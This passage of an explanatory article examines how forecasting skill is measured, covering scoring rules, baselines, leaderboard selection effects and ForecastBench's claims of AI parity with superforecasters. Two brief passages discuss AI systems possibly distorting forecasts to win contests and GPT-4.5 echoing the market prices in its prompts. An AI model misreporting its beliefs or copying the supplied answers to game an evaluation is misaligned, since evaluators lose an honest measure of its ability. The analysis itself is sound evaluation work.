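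Luck alone is a weak explanation for a gain that large. Someone making fair bets has at most about a 1-in-54,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.9 million (35 divided by 1.9 million), however they size their bets, because fair bets break even on average. Luck alone would produce one such winner only if tens of thousands of people had been trying something similarly bold.

A small amount of skill could be enough, though. Suppose a trader stakes 10% of the account on each bet, at even odds, and wins 55% of the time. The typical result after about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months, is $1.9 million. But an equally skilled trader whose luck was one standard deviation worse would end with about $18,000. (The real path must have been different, since many mispriced markets can absorb only a few thousand dollars.) If several people traded this way, an investor would hear about the one with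 $1.9 million, and the size of the profit would be weak evidence of how much better that person's forecasts were.

Luck explains the stock market figure more easily. The portfolio was "market-neutral", meaning its bets were supposed to cancel out the market's overall rise or fall. If such portfolios' returns typically vary by 15 percentage points a year, about one in 20 portfolios picked without skill would be at least 25 points ahead after a year. The blog post acknowledges that the result could be luck, but adds that the company reported similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. Those results would make luck a less likely explanation if the company didn't choose them from a longer list.

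People who lose money rarely announce it. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the US midterm elections of November 2026, and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, according to research described in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. These figures show how unrepresentative a winner's story is, but not whether the winners were skilled, since both skill and a few large lucky bets can concentrate profits.

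Even a winner's own record can leave out its weaker results. Agarwal lists Preseen's tournament successes, including third place in the spring Metaculus Cup, but does not mention that, according to the blog post, one of its bots was in about 40th place partway through the summer edition.

### Many entries on one leaderboard

A leaderboard shows more of the losers, so readers can estimate how much luck to expect at the top. Dominus compared each of the 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 settled market questions with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters were significantly better. Dominus calculated that chance alone would produce about 2.2 such results on average.

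Dominus nevertheless considers it fair to test the superforecasters and Cassi without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison group from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute named in July because it had ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard. Cassi's result (p = 0.004) would be much more convincing if it came from questions that settled after July.

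A single team can create the same problem by entering many versions of its system. If ten versions are equally good and have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.015, the best scorer will look 0.023 better than it really is, on average. Versions of one system usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the boost falls to about 0.012, which is still larger than many of the gaps that developers advertise.

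### Playing to win

Prizes can lead people to submit riskier forecasts than their honest ones. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions and 30 rivals, in which one player knew the true probability distribution behind every answer. When this player reported it honestly, they finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected if all 31 players were equal. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These two figures may be slightly too high because they come from the best of many distortions tried, but each is based on 5,000 simulated contests, and the gain is too large to be only noise. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

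Longer contests don't remove the incentive if many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about US policy in 2025, asked before the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners, but someone who wants first place should pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

Suppose an election is a toss-up and 20 policies each have an 80% chance of being adopted if party A wins and a 20% chance if party B wins. The policies are otherwise independent. An honest forecaster says 50% for each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A bold forecaster who assumes that A will win says 80% for each and can expect 0.16 if A wins and 0.52 if B wins. The bold forecaster's overall expected score is 0.34, which is much worse, but this forecaster still beats the honest one about 46% of the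 time. Against ten honest rivals, the bold forecaster has the same chance of finishing first outright.

A team that can submit two entries could assume that A wins in one and that B wins in the other. At least one entry would beat the honest forecasters about 91% of the time, and the team could then announce a winning system.

Paleka and colleagues quote the human winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They found it unclear whether AI systems do this. The same effect can occur without anyone intending it. If developers submit many systems with different biases, the one whose bias happens to fit the year's main event will tend to come first.

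### Evidence that would support a winner

A reader first needs to know how many attempts were made, because one perfect record among ten systems is far more surprising than one among 1,024. A founder could disclose every account, model version and leaderboard entry, including the abandoned ones, and an exchange could report how many accounts followed similar strategies.

New results are more useful still if the developer names the system first and stops changing it. A short retest barely separates skill from luck. On ten more toss-ups, a guesser gets at least eight right about 5% of the time, and a forecaster with a true hit rate of 60% does so only 17% of the time. With 200 new questions, a pass mark of 112 correct answers would pass about 5% of guessers and nearly 90% of the 60% forecasters. These figures assume independent questions, and a set that depends on one election would need to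 be much larger.

Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing a system over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the settlement dates have to differ between periods, so that a single election affects only one of them. They also suggest borrowing risk-adjusted returns from finance, which compare the average profit with how much profits vary. A trader who made $1.9 million from 2,000 modest bets on unrelated events would do well on such a measure, unlike one who made the same amount from a few huge bets.

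The full list of bets would settle much of the doubt about a trading claim by showing whether anyone added money along the way and how much profit remains without the five most profitable events. Later losses would be harder to interpret. The founder in the blog post said the AI could not repeat its Kalshi gains because it had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems had arrived. If so, the earlier profits could reflect real skill and still be a poor guide to future earnings.

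## What proper scoring rules correct and what they leave

A forecaster judged by hit rate has no reason to work out whether a likely event has a 51% chance or a 99% chance. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score correct this, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. But an honest forecaster can still score well because the questions were easy, and two proper scores can disagree about who forecast better.

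### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The earlier proof, for crisis forecasts, used the slope of the expected score. Rearranging the formula gives a shorter proof. Let q now be the true chance of an event and p the probability the forecaster states (the letters had the opposite roles before). The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast p equals the true probability q. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this proof to justify scoring AI forecasters by Brier score instead of trading profit, which also depends on when and how much a trader bets. Forecasters don't know q, but the same algebra with their own belief in place of q shows that they can expect the best score by stating that belief.

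The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating a probability. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance of happening. Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, while someone who says 100% can expect 0.40. Small misstatements carry small penalties, so saying 70% adds only 0.01.

All three forecasters have the same expected hit rate, 60%, and so does anyone who states a probability above 50%. No forecast has a higher expected hit rate than the honest one, so the hit rate is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because many dishonest forecasts do equally well. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) draws the same distinction between the Brier score and the share of wrong calls.

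The plain, unsquared gap between probability and outcome is a worse score because it encourages exaggeration. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected gap is q + p(1 − 2q). *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows this in different notation. The formula is linear in p, so a forecast of 0 or 100% always minimizes the expected gap unless q is exactly one half. For the 60% event, the expected gap is 0.48 for the honest forecaster and 0.40 for the one who says 100%.

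### The logarithmic score

The other common proper score is the logarithmic score. It is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so lower is again better and a 50% forecast always scores 0.69. The expected score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when above it, so the expected score is lowest at p = q.

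The two scores differ most on confident misses.

| Probability given to an event that doesn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% makes its Brier score about a fifth worse if the event doesn't happen, but doubles its logarithmic score. A single miss at 100% makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts are, so anyone using this score has to keep forecasts above 0% and below 100%.

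This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a type of event happens 95% of the time, and one forecaster always says 99% and another always says 90%. The 99% forecaster has the better expected Brier score (0.0491 against 0.0500), but the 90% forecaster has the better expected logarithmic score (0.215 against 0.240). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters persist even with infinite data. They advise choosing the score to suit the use. An insurer covering the 5% of cases where the event doesn't happen would probably favour the logarithmic score, because the 99% forecaster puts that risk at a fifth of its true level and the 90% forecaster puts it at twice its true level. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic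 one, so two people could rank differently on the two sites even if each made the same forecasts on both.

The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors on rare events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models about simulated worlds, including cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity. They replayed each city 1,000 times from the same starting point, so they could estimate the true chance q of an event and measure the squared error (p − q)² of a forecast p directly. City events with a true chance of 5% or less had an average chance of 1.5%. Every model overestimated these rare events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. A forecast of 5% when the chance is 1.5% overstates the risk more than threefold but adds only 0.0012 to the expected Brier score. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic measure for these questions.

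### Murphy's three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote about Finley's tornado forecasts, split the Brier score into three parts. Sort N forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Group k has n_k forecasts at probability p_k, and the event happens in a share o_k of them. If o is the share of all N questions on which the event happens, then

Brier score = o(1 − o) + (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)².

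The term o(1 − o) is the outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. The next term is the calibration error, the gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened. The last term, discrimination, measures how far each group's event frequency differs from the overall frequency. It is subtracted because greater discrimination improves the score.

The economists' forecasts of currency crises in 100 countries are a convenient test of proper scoring rules. Crises hit four of the 80 countries that the calibrated economist considered safer and six of the other 20. The table adds an economist who sorts the countries into the same two groups but exaggerates the risk for both.

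| Probabilities stated | Outcome uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 30% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 20% or 60% | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.116 |
| 10% everywhere | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% everywhere | 0.090 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.900 |

The exaggerator's calibration error is 0.8 × (0.20 − 0.05)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.036. Both economists who sort the countries have a discrimination score of 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.010.

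The exaggerator knows as much as the calibrated economist about which countries are at risk, yet scores worse than an economist who gives every country 10%. Platt scaling could correct most of the exaggeration, because it can adjust the probabilities while keeping the countries in the same order. It can't help the economist who gives every country 10%, since the adjusted probabilities would still all be the same.

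The split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical. Analysts often group all forecasts between, say, 20% and 30%, and the result then depends on where they draw the lines. Small groups also make a forecaster look miscalibrated by chance. If a forecaster correctly gives ten independent events a 50% chance each, the expected calibration error for that group is still 0.025. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* notes that researchers were still debating the exact form of the split half a century after Murphy's paper. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the split from the Brier score to other strictly proper scores and to questions with more than two answers.

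### Scores from different sets of questions

Outcome uncertainty depends on the questions, so a change of questions can look like a change in skill. Li and colleagues split Claude Opus's Brier scores into calibration error, discrimination and outcome uncertainty for Polymarket questions that settled by the end of 2024 and for those that settled from 30 June 2025. The score improved from 0.207 on the earlier questions to 0.193 on the later ones. Calibration error fell by 0.011, but discrimination fell by 0.014, so together they made the score slightly worse. The improvement came from outcome uncertainty, which fell from 0.233 to 0.215 because the later outcomes were more lopsided.

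A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b is calibrated and can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.0475 for 5% events and 0.0099 for 1% events. Someone who answers only questions about 1% events can therefore publish a score of about 0.01 by giving every question the same 1% probability.

Question sets that mix base rates bring a further problem, which Paleka and colleagues illustrate with 50 "even" questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 rare-event questions that have a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts perfectly which rare events will happen and states 50% on every even question. Another states 5% on every rare-event question but improves the Brier score on the even questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The table adds logarithmic scores, assuming that the second forecaster is calibrated and gets 0.15 by stating about 18% or 82% on each even question.

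| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates everywhere | 0.149 | 0.446 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| Better on even questions | 0.099 | 0.338 |

Under the Brier score, perfect foresight about the rare events improves the average score half as much as the gain on the even-odds questions. Paleka and colleagues consider this a fault, since developers who compete on the average will work on those questions even if the rare events are earthquakes. Under the logarithmic score, the two improvements count almost equally.

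They also say that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% ones. If the questions are split evenly between the two kinds, that is true only when the rare events have a base rate below about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score by 0.01 per question, while perfectly predicting events with a 5% base rate improves it by 0.0475.

The mix of questions can also determine whether a forecaster beats a constant forecast of 50%. Lee and colleagues asked the same 24 models about a simulated strategy game. On 750 questions with true chances between 5% and 95%, every model did worse than a constant 50%. On a broader set of 1,100 questions that included rare events, nine models beat it, because 50% is a bad forecast for something that almost never happens. The models that did best on the rare events gave low probabilities in general, which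 hurt them on the other questions.

Several methods try to put different question sets on one scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench first ranked forecasters by plain Brier score, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. It now adjusts for difficulty. In the formula Kevin Murphy gives, the adjusted score is the Brier score minus the question's estimated difficulty, plus the average difficulty. If the average is 0.10, a score of 0.15 on a question with difficulty 0.20 becomes 0.05, and a score of 0.04 on a question with difficulty 0.02 becomes 0.12. The adjusted score remains proper as long as forecasters can't influence the difficulty estimate.

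For questions taken from prediction markets, the institute uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty. For the rest, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together, so errors in the estimates become errors in the ranking. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems are now answering entirely different ones. Despite Good Judgment's commercial interest, the concern is reasonable. When Kučinskas and colleagues compared the two groups, the superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017. If the estimates had understated one set's difficulty by an average of 0.01, that error alone would have accounted for more than half of the gap.

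### Good calibration with little information

Some developers report only calibration, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become the next pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. One of the front-runners then wins.

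| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 10% for front-runners, 0.5% for others | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The forecaster who identified the front-runners has better Brier and logarithmic scores but worse calibration. Some of that calibration error arises because there is only one conclave. Only one cardinal can win, so the share of front-runners who win is either 0 or 20%, never the stated 10%. Over many conclaves, the error would shrink if a front-runner won about half the time. The 1% forecaster's calibration is perfect whoever wins, because exactly one of the 100 cardinals becomes pope.

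*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives a real example from image recognition. A 2022 paper by Gupta and Ramdas had judged ways of recalibrating image classifiers only by their calibration error. Its preferred method sorts the stated probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the frequency observed in its bin. Resin rescored the results on a test with 100 kinds of image. The method had cut calibration error by more than 90%, but it had also raised the Brier score to 2.6 times its previous value and reduced the share of images labelled correctly from 78% to 48%. Almost all of the loss was in discrimination. A smoother method that preserved more of the differences between probabilities slightly improved both calibration and the Brier score.

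Calibration still matters to people who use the probabilities to decide how much risk to take. Yang and colleagues show that a forecaster with better calibration but a worse Brier score can lead a cautious decision-maker to better choices.

### Wrongly settled questions

All these scores depend on the recorded outcomes being right. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions incorrectly or in disputed ways, and that an automated method that settles questions using web search was wrong 1–5% of the time.

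Suppose 2% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. An event with a 99.9% chance of happening will be recorded as having happened 97.9% of the time. A forecaster who honestly says 99.9% can expect a logarithmic score of 0.146, but saying 98% would improve it to 0.102. The same change improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, from 0.0209 to 0.0205. Under both scores, forecasters do better by predicting what the record will show than by predicting what will happen, but the incentive is much stronger with the logarithmic score.

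Paleka and colleagues calculated the best cap on forecasts when true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If a share η of outcomes is wrong, a forecaster who knows the true chances gets the best expected logarithmic score from this kind of capping by keeping every forecast at least 2η/(1 + 2η) away from 0 and 100%. With 2% errors, forecasts should stay between about 4% and 96%. The gain is tiny, about 0.0008 on an average score of 0.52, because few questions in such a set are near the extremes. It would be larger on ForecastBench, where many market questions have prices near 0 or 100%.

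Settlement errors also favour cautious forecasters in comparisons. If one question in 100 is settled wrongly, the error worsens the average Brier score by 0.0098 for a forecaster who gave the true outcome 99%, but by only 0.0060 for one who gave it 80%. That difference of nearly 0.004 is about twice FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd in its backtest. Anyone correcting settlements needs to check them without looking at who benefits, since reviewing only a favoured system's misses would select questions by outcome.

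### Where the guarantee ends

The proof that honest forecasts earn the best expected score applies to a fixed set of questions. It no longer holds if forecasters can skip questions, if reviewers choose cases by outcome, or if only first place wins a prize. It can also fail when someone transforms the score. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which forecast is best, but other transformations may.

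The Forecasting Research Institute's Brier Index replaced the adjusted Brier score as ForecastBench's main measure in March 2026. The index is 100% × (1 − √Brier score), so a constant 50% forecast gets 50% and perfect foresight gets 100%. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6%, which is easier to read. Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between the forecast and the outcome. It can therefore reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect an index of 52% by forecasting 60%, and 60% by forecasting 100%.

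The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and said it didn't affect the ranking. That is right, because the leaderboard averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. The incentive to exaggerate also shrinks as the number of questions grows, and is negligible over several hundred.

The new scale did, however, change the institute's forecast of when AI systems would match superforecasters. Extending a straight line through past results had given a date of March 2027, and the same method gave May 2027 with the Brier Index. The institute explained that the date moved because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. AI systems have since roughly matched superforecasters, earlier than either date.

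### Several scores or one

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, because each measures something the others underweight. If a system leads on all of them, they suggest also measuring its advantage over other forecasters, for example through market profits. Developers may then advertise only the score that makes their system look best. Yang and colleagues' main results from Prophet Arena, which cover 1,367 events, include plenty of scores to choose from.

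| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Returned per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

(Calibration error here is the average unsquared gap between stated probability and frequency, so it isn't comparable with Murphy's term.)

Llama 4 Scout's developer could truthfully say the model was better calibrated than the market, although the model's Brier score was much worse. Claude Sonnet 4's developer could advertise the best calibration of the five models in the main results, or a higher return than the market baseline, without mentioning that a dollar bet on the model's forecasts returned 91 cents.

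Publishing several scores is still better than publishing one, provided the developer names the main score beforehand. With three independent scores, as with three categories, a forecaster no better than the market has a 14% chance of at least one significant lead by luck, but only a one-in-8,000 chance of a significant lead on all three. Scores calculated from the same forecasts are usually correlated, which brings the two chances closer together, but requiring a lead on every score remains the stricter test.

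The main score should depend on what people will use the forecasts for. The logarithmic score suits rare disasters, as long as the settlements are reliable and the same cap applies to everyone's forecasts. The Brier score is safer when a few settlements may be wrong. Calibration works better as a supporting measure, because a forecaster can get a low calibration error by repeating the base rate.

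## Comparing with base rates, market prices and human forecasters

Easy questions improve a Brier score, so the score means little without a baseline's score on the same questions for comparison. But whoever reports the result usually picks the baseline too, and one that is easy to beat can make weak forecasts look skilful.

### One forecaster, three baselines

The skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

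The skill score is 100% for perfect foresight, zero for matching the baseline, and negative for doing worse than the baseline. The economist who gave 80 countries a 5% chance of a currency crisis and 20 countries a 30% chance had a Brier score of 0.080. If a prediction market had priced the same 100 possible crises and had a better Brier score of 0.075, the economist's skill score with the market as the baseline would be negative.

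| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Economist's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every country | 0.250 | 68% |
| Base rate of 10% for every country | 0.090 | 11% |
| Market price | 0.075 | −7% |

The economist could truthfully report any of the three figures. The 68% mostly reflects how rare crises were, since forecasting 10% for every country would also beat the constant 50% forecast, by 64%. The base rate depends on how the analyst groups the cases. A baseline with one rate for the 80 safer countries and another for the 20 riskier ones would have matched the economist's forecasts exactly, giving the economist a skill score of zero.

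In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters and GPT-4.5, then the best language model on its ForecastBench test, with a baseline that forecasts 50% on every question. The superforecasters' score of 0.081 was 68% better than the baseline, and GPT-4.5's 0.101 was 60% better. The institute also reported that GPT-4.5's score was 25% worse than the superforecasters'. Both comparisons are correct, but the eight-point gap in the first sounds smaller because almost any sensible forecaster does well against a constant 50%.

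Small errors can also change a skill score greatly when the baseline is nearly perfect. If a market correctly prices an event at 1%, a forecaster who says 5% can expect a skill score of about −16%. The same four-point error on an event correctly priced at 50% gives about −0.6%. For this reason, analysts who mix easy and hard questions often report the plain difference between the two Brier scores instead.

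### A base rate calculated with hindsight

The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues compared its six models with a baseline that gave every question the same probability, the share of test-period questions that settled as "yes". The baseline scored 0.216, or 0.217 on the smaller set of questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered.

| Model | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
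| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 27% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 24% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 23% | 11% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.210 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.234 | 6% | −8% |

All six models beat a constant forecast of 50%. The four Claude models also clearly beat the base rate, but Qwen 32B's small lead over it could be luck, and Qwen 7B did significantly worse than the base rate.

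As with Brier's 30% for rain, nobody could have known this share beforehand. The score of 0.216 implies that about 32% of the questions resolved "yes", assuming that "no" was the more common answer, as it usually is on Polymarket. On the study's earlier questions, the share was about 37%. Someone who forecast 37% for every later question would have scored 0.219, so hindsight made the baseline only slightly harder to beat.

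Hindsight helps more in small samples. A base rate calculated from n outcomes scores better on those outcomes than the true long-run rate does, by a fraction 1/n on average. That advantage is negligible with 1,500 questions but is 10% with ten.

Li and colleagues asked whether language models can predict the future well and answered "Barely". They tested models from 2024 and 2025 without search, so their verdict doesn't apply to the best current systems, which look for news before they answer. A comparison with the base rate also can't show whether the models' forecasts added anything to Polymarket's prices.

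### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a live test for AI systems and people. A new round comes out every two weeks and now has 500 questions of two types.

Half of the questions are data-series questions, which software generates from templates and public data. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later, and another whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. Each data-series question can ask for forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and a forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND. One of these asked whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The overall score gives the two types equal weight.

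On the main leaderboard, called the tournament board, developers can use any tools they like. For each market question, the benchmark also gives them the crowd forecast from about ten days before the deadline. But the difficulty adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts were due. An entry's adjusted score on market questions is therefore how much better or worse it did than that later price, plus a constant that is the same for every entry.

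Data-series questions have no market price to compare with, and the superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, so comparing it with the superforecasters depends on older models that answered questions from both sets.

Some of the benchmark's original rules rewarded agreement with the crowd. Until a market question settled, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its distance from the crowd's latest forecast. They also filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd's probability on the due date, so a system that skipped every market question would have scored as well as the crowd. They acknowledged that some people might find this too generous. The benchmark now fills these gaps with 50%.

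### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and found a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

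A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence of a difference, but it isn't strong evidence of equality either, because a small sample can give a high p-value even when one side is more accurate.

The results on market questions are too uncertain to tell whether Cassi or the superforecasters are more accurate. According to Dominus, who analysed the benchmark's data in August 2026, the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 and Cassi beat it by 0.0220. The intervals around those figures imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference between them, so the data are compatible with anything from a superforecaster lead of 0.020 to a Cassi lead of 0.029. To show that two forecasters are within 0.01 of each other, a standard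 equivalence test would need a standard error about half as large, and so roughly four times as many questions.

Cassi first ranked above the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June. That was 50 days after 10 May, the date in the entry's name, and ForecastBench lists new entries on the tournament board only after 50 days. So the ranking probably changed because a new version became eligible that day, rather than because an existing one gradually caught up.

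Cassi's questions also had less time to settle than the superforecasters' questions, with about three months before Dominus's cutoff in August compared with two years. In Prophet Arena, the models' lead over the market depended on how far away the outcome was, so subtracting the market's score doesn't correct for that. It isn't clear whether the difference in time favors Cassi or the superforecasters.

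The institute was open about most of these limits. It warned in its report that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, that it had last asked superforecasters for forecasts in 2024, and that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It considered the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. The table it posted with the announcement, which de Neufville (2026) reproduces in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had the superforecasters' median forecast in the top row.

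### A leaderboard with half the questions

The same July report said that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. A headline could truthfully have said that 17 AI systems had beaten superforecasters on ForecastBench, even though the main leaderboard supported only a statistical tie between the best few systems and the superforecasters.

The preliminary board gives early results for new entries and scores only data-series questions. An entry appears once at least 225 of these questions have settled, typically about ten days after submission. The two shortest data-series forecasts look 7 and 30 days ahead, so a new entry's first ranking depends entirely on the 7-day forecasts.

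Good Judgment described an earlier case of the same confusion. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, and some commentators said AI had caught up. As more questions resolved, three of the four fell below the superforecasters by mid-April. On the tournament board, the superforecasters ranked first overall and led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

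The AI systems' strength on data-series questions is probably real. Looking up figures and calculating base rates helps with these questions, and software can do both quickly for hundreds of them. The institute also expects many of the 17 to stay ahead on these questions, because early rankings were fairly stable in its analysis.

But superforecasters are a strange baseline for some of these questions. As Good Judgment points out, nobody would have hired them to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorologists already have models for that. A system that beats superforecasters at predicting temperatures may still be worse than an ordinary weather forecast. AI developers can also study the question templates and train their systems on similar questions, whereas the superforecasters in 2024 saw them for the first time.

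### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the parity report. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so a claim of parity threatens its business.

Good Judgment's main complaint was that a "frozen human baseline" from 2024 can't show how good superforecasters are now. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although the company's research found that teams do better than individuals. In its April post, the company estimated that about eight people had answered each question, compared with at least 16 in even a basic commission.

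These objections would be strong if the institute had claimed that AI matches superforecasters' best work, but it claimed only that AI had matched them on its benchmark. AI systems also give just one forecast per market question, so, like the humans, they couldn't update their forecasts. But someone deciding whether to replace a team of superforecasters would need a comparison with such a team, and ForecastBench doesn't provide one.

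Good Judgment also questioned the institute's suggestion that market questions test judgement about unusual events. Two of the institute's examples asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Both questions can be settled with sports or climate databases, so they resemble the data-series questions.

Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* backtest of US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. An AI system did about as well as the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 decision. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The backtest is a useful warning that a system can match the market by copying it, but the test covered only about 14 decisions in a single field, because the Federal Reserve holds just eight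 scheduled meetings a year.

The reply also noted that Metaculus's Pros had beaten bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That argument is now weaker, because Wilson reports a lead of only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026 (p = 0.935).

### What copying the market price would score

Copying had already affected ForecastBench. In October 2025, the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference across all of them was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

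Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying every market price. On 11 August 2026, the average difficulty of the market questions was 0.0769. A forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would neither beat nor trail the market, so their adjusted Brier score would equal that average. The formula from Kučinskas and colleagues converts it to a Brier Index of 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. The older price supplied in the prompts was less accurate by 0.0076, so copying it would give 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9.

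| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copy of the older price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own runs of language models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows are medians from 30 pairs of runs on identical questions. In 29 of the 30 pairs, the model scored higher when the prompt included the market price, typically by about 16 points. The models still scored lower than if they had repeated that price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average. These runs used basic prompts without news, and a system with good research tools might have better reasons to change the price.

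The superforecasters had also seen the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right". They still did much better than a forecaster who simply copied the price would have, which is stronger evidence of skill than their raw Brier score of 0.0830. The market's Brier score was 0.1003 on the same 57 questions, so their skill score was 17% against the market and 67% against a constant forecast of 50%.

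Good Judgment's April figures can be used to check this calculation. The superforecasters' index of 80.3 corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of about 0.039. Adding back their lead of 0.0173 gives an average difficulty of 0.056, so a copy of the due-date price would have had an index of about 76.3. The best AI system on market questions had an index of 75.8, slightly behind the market.

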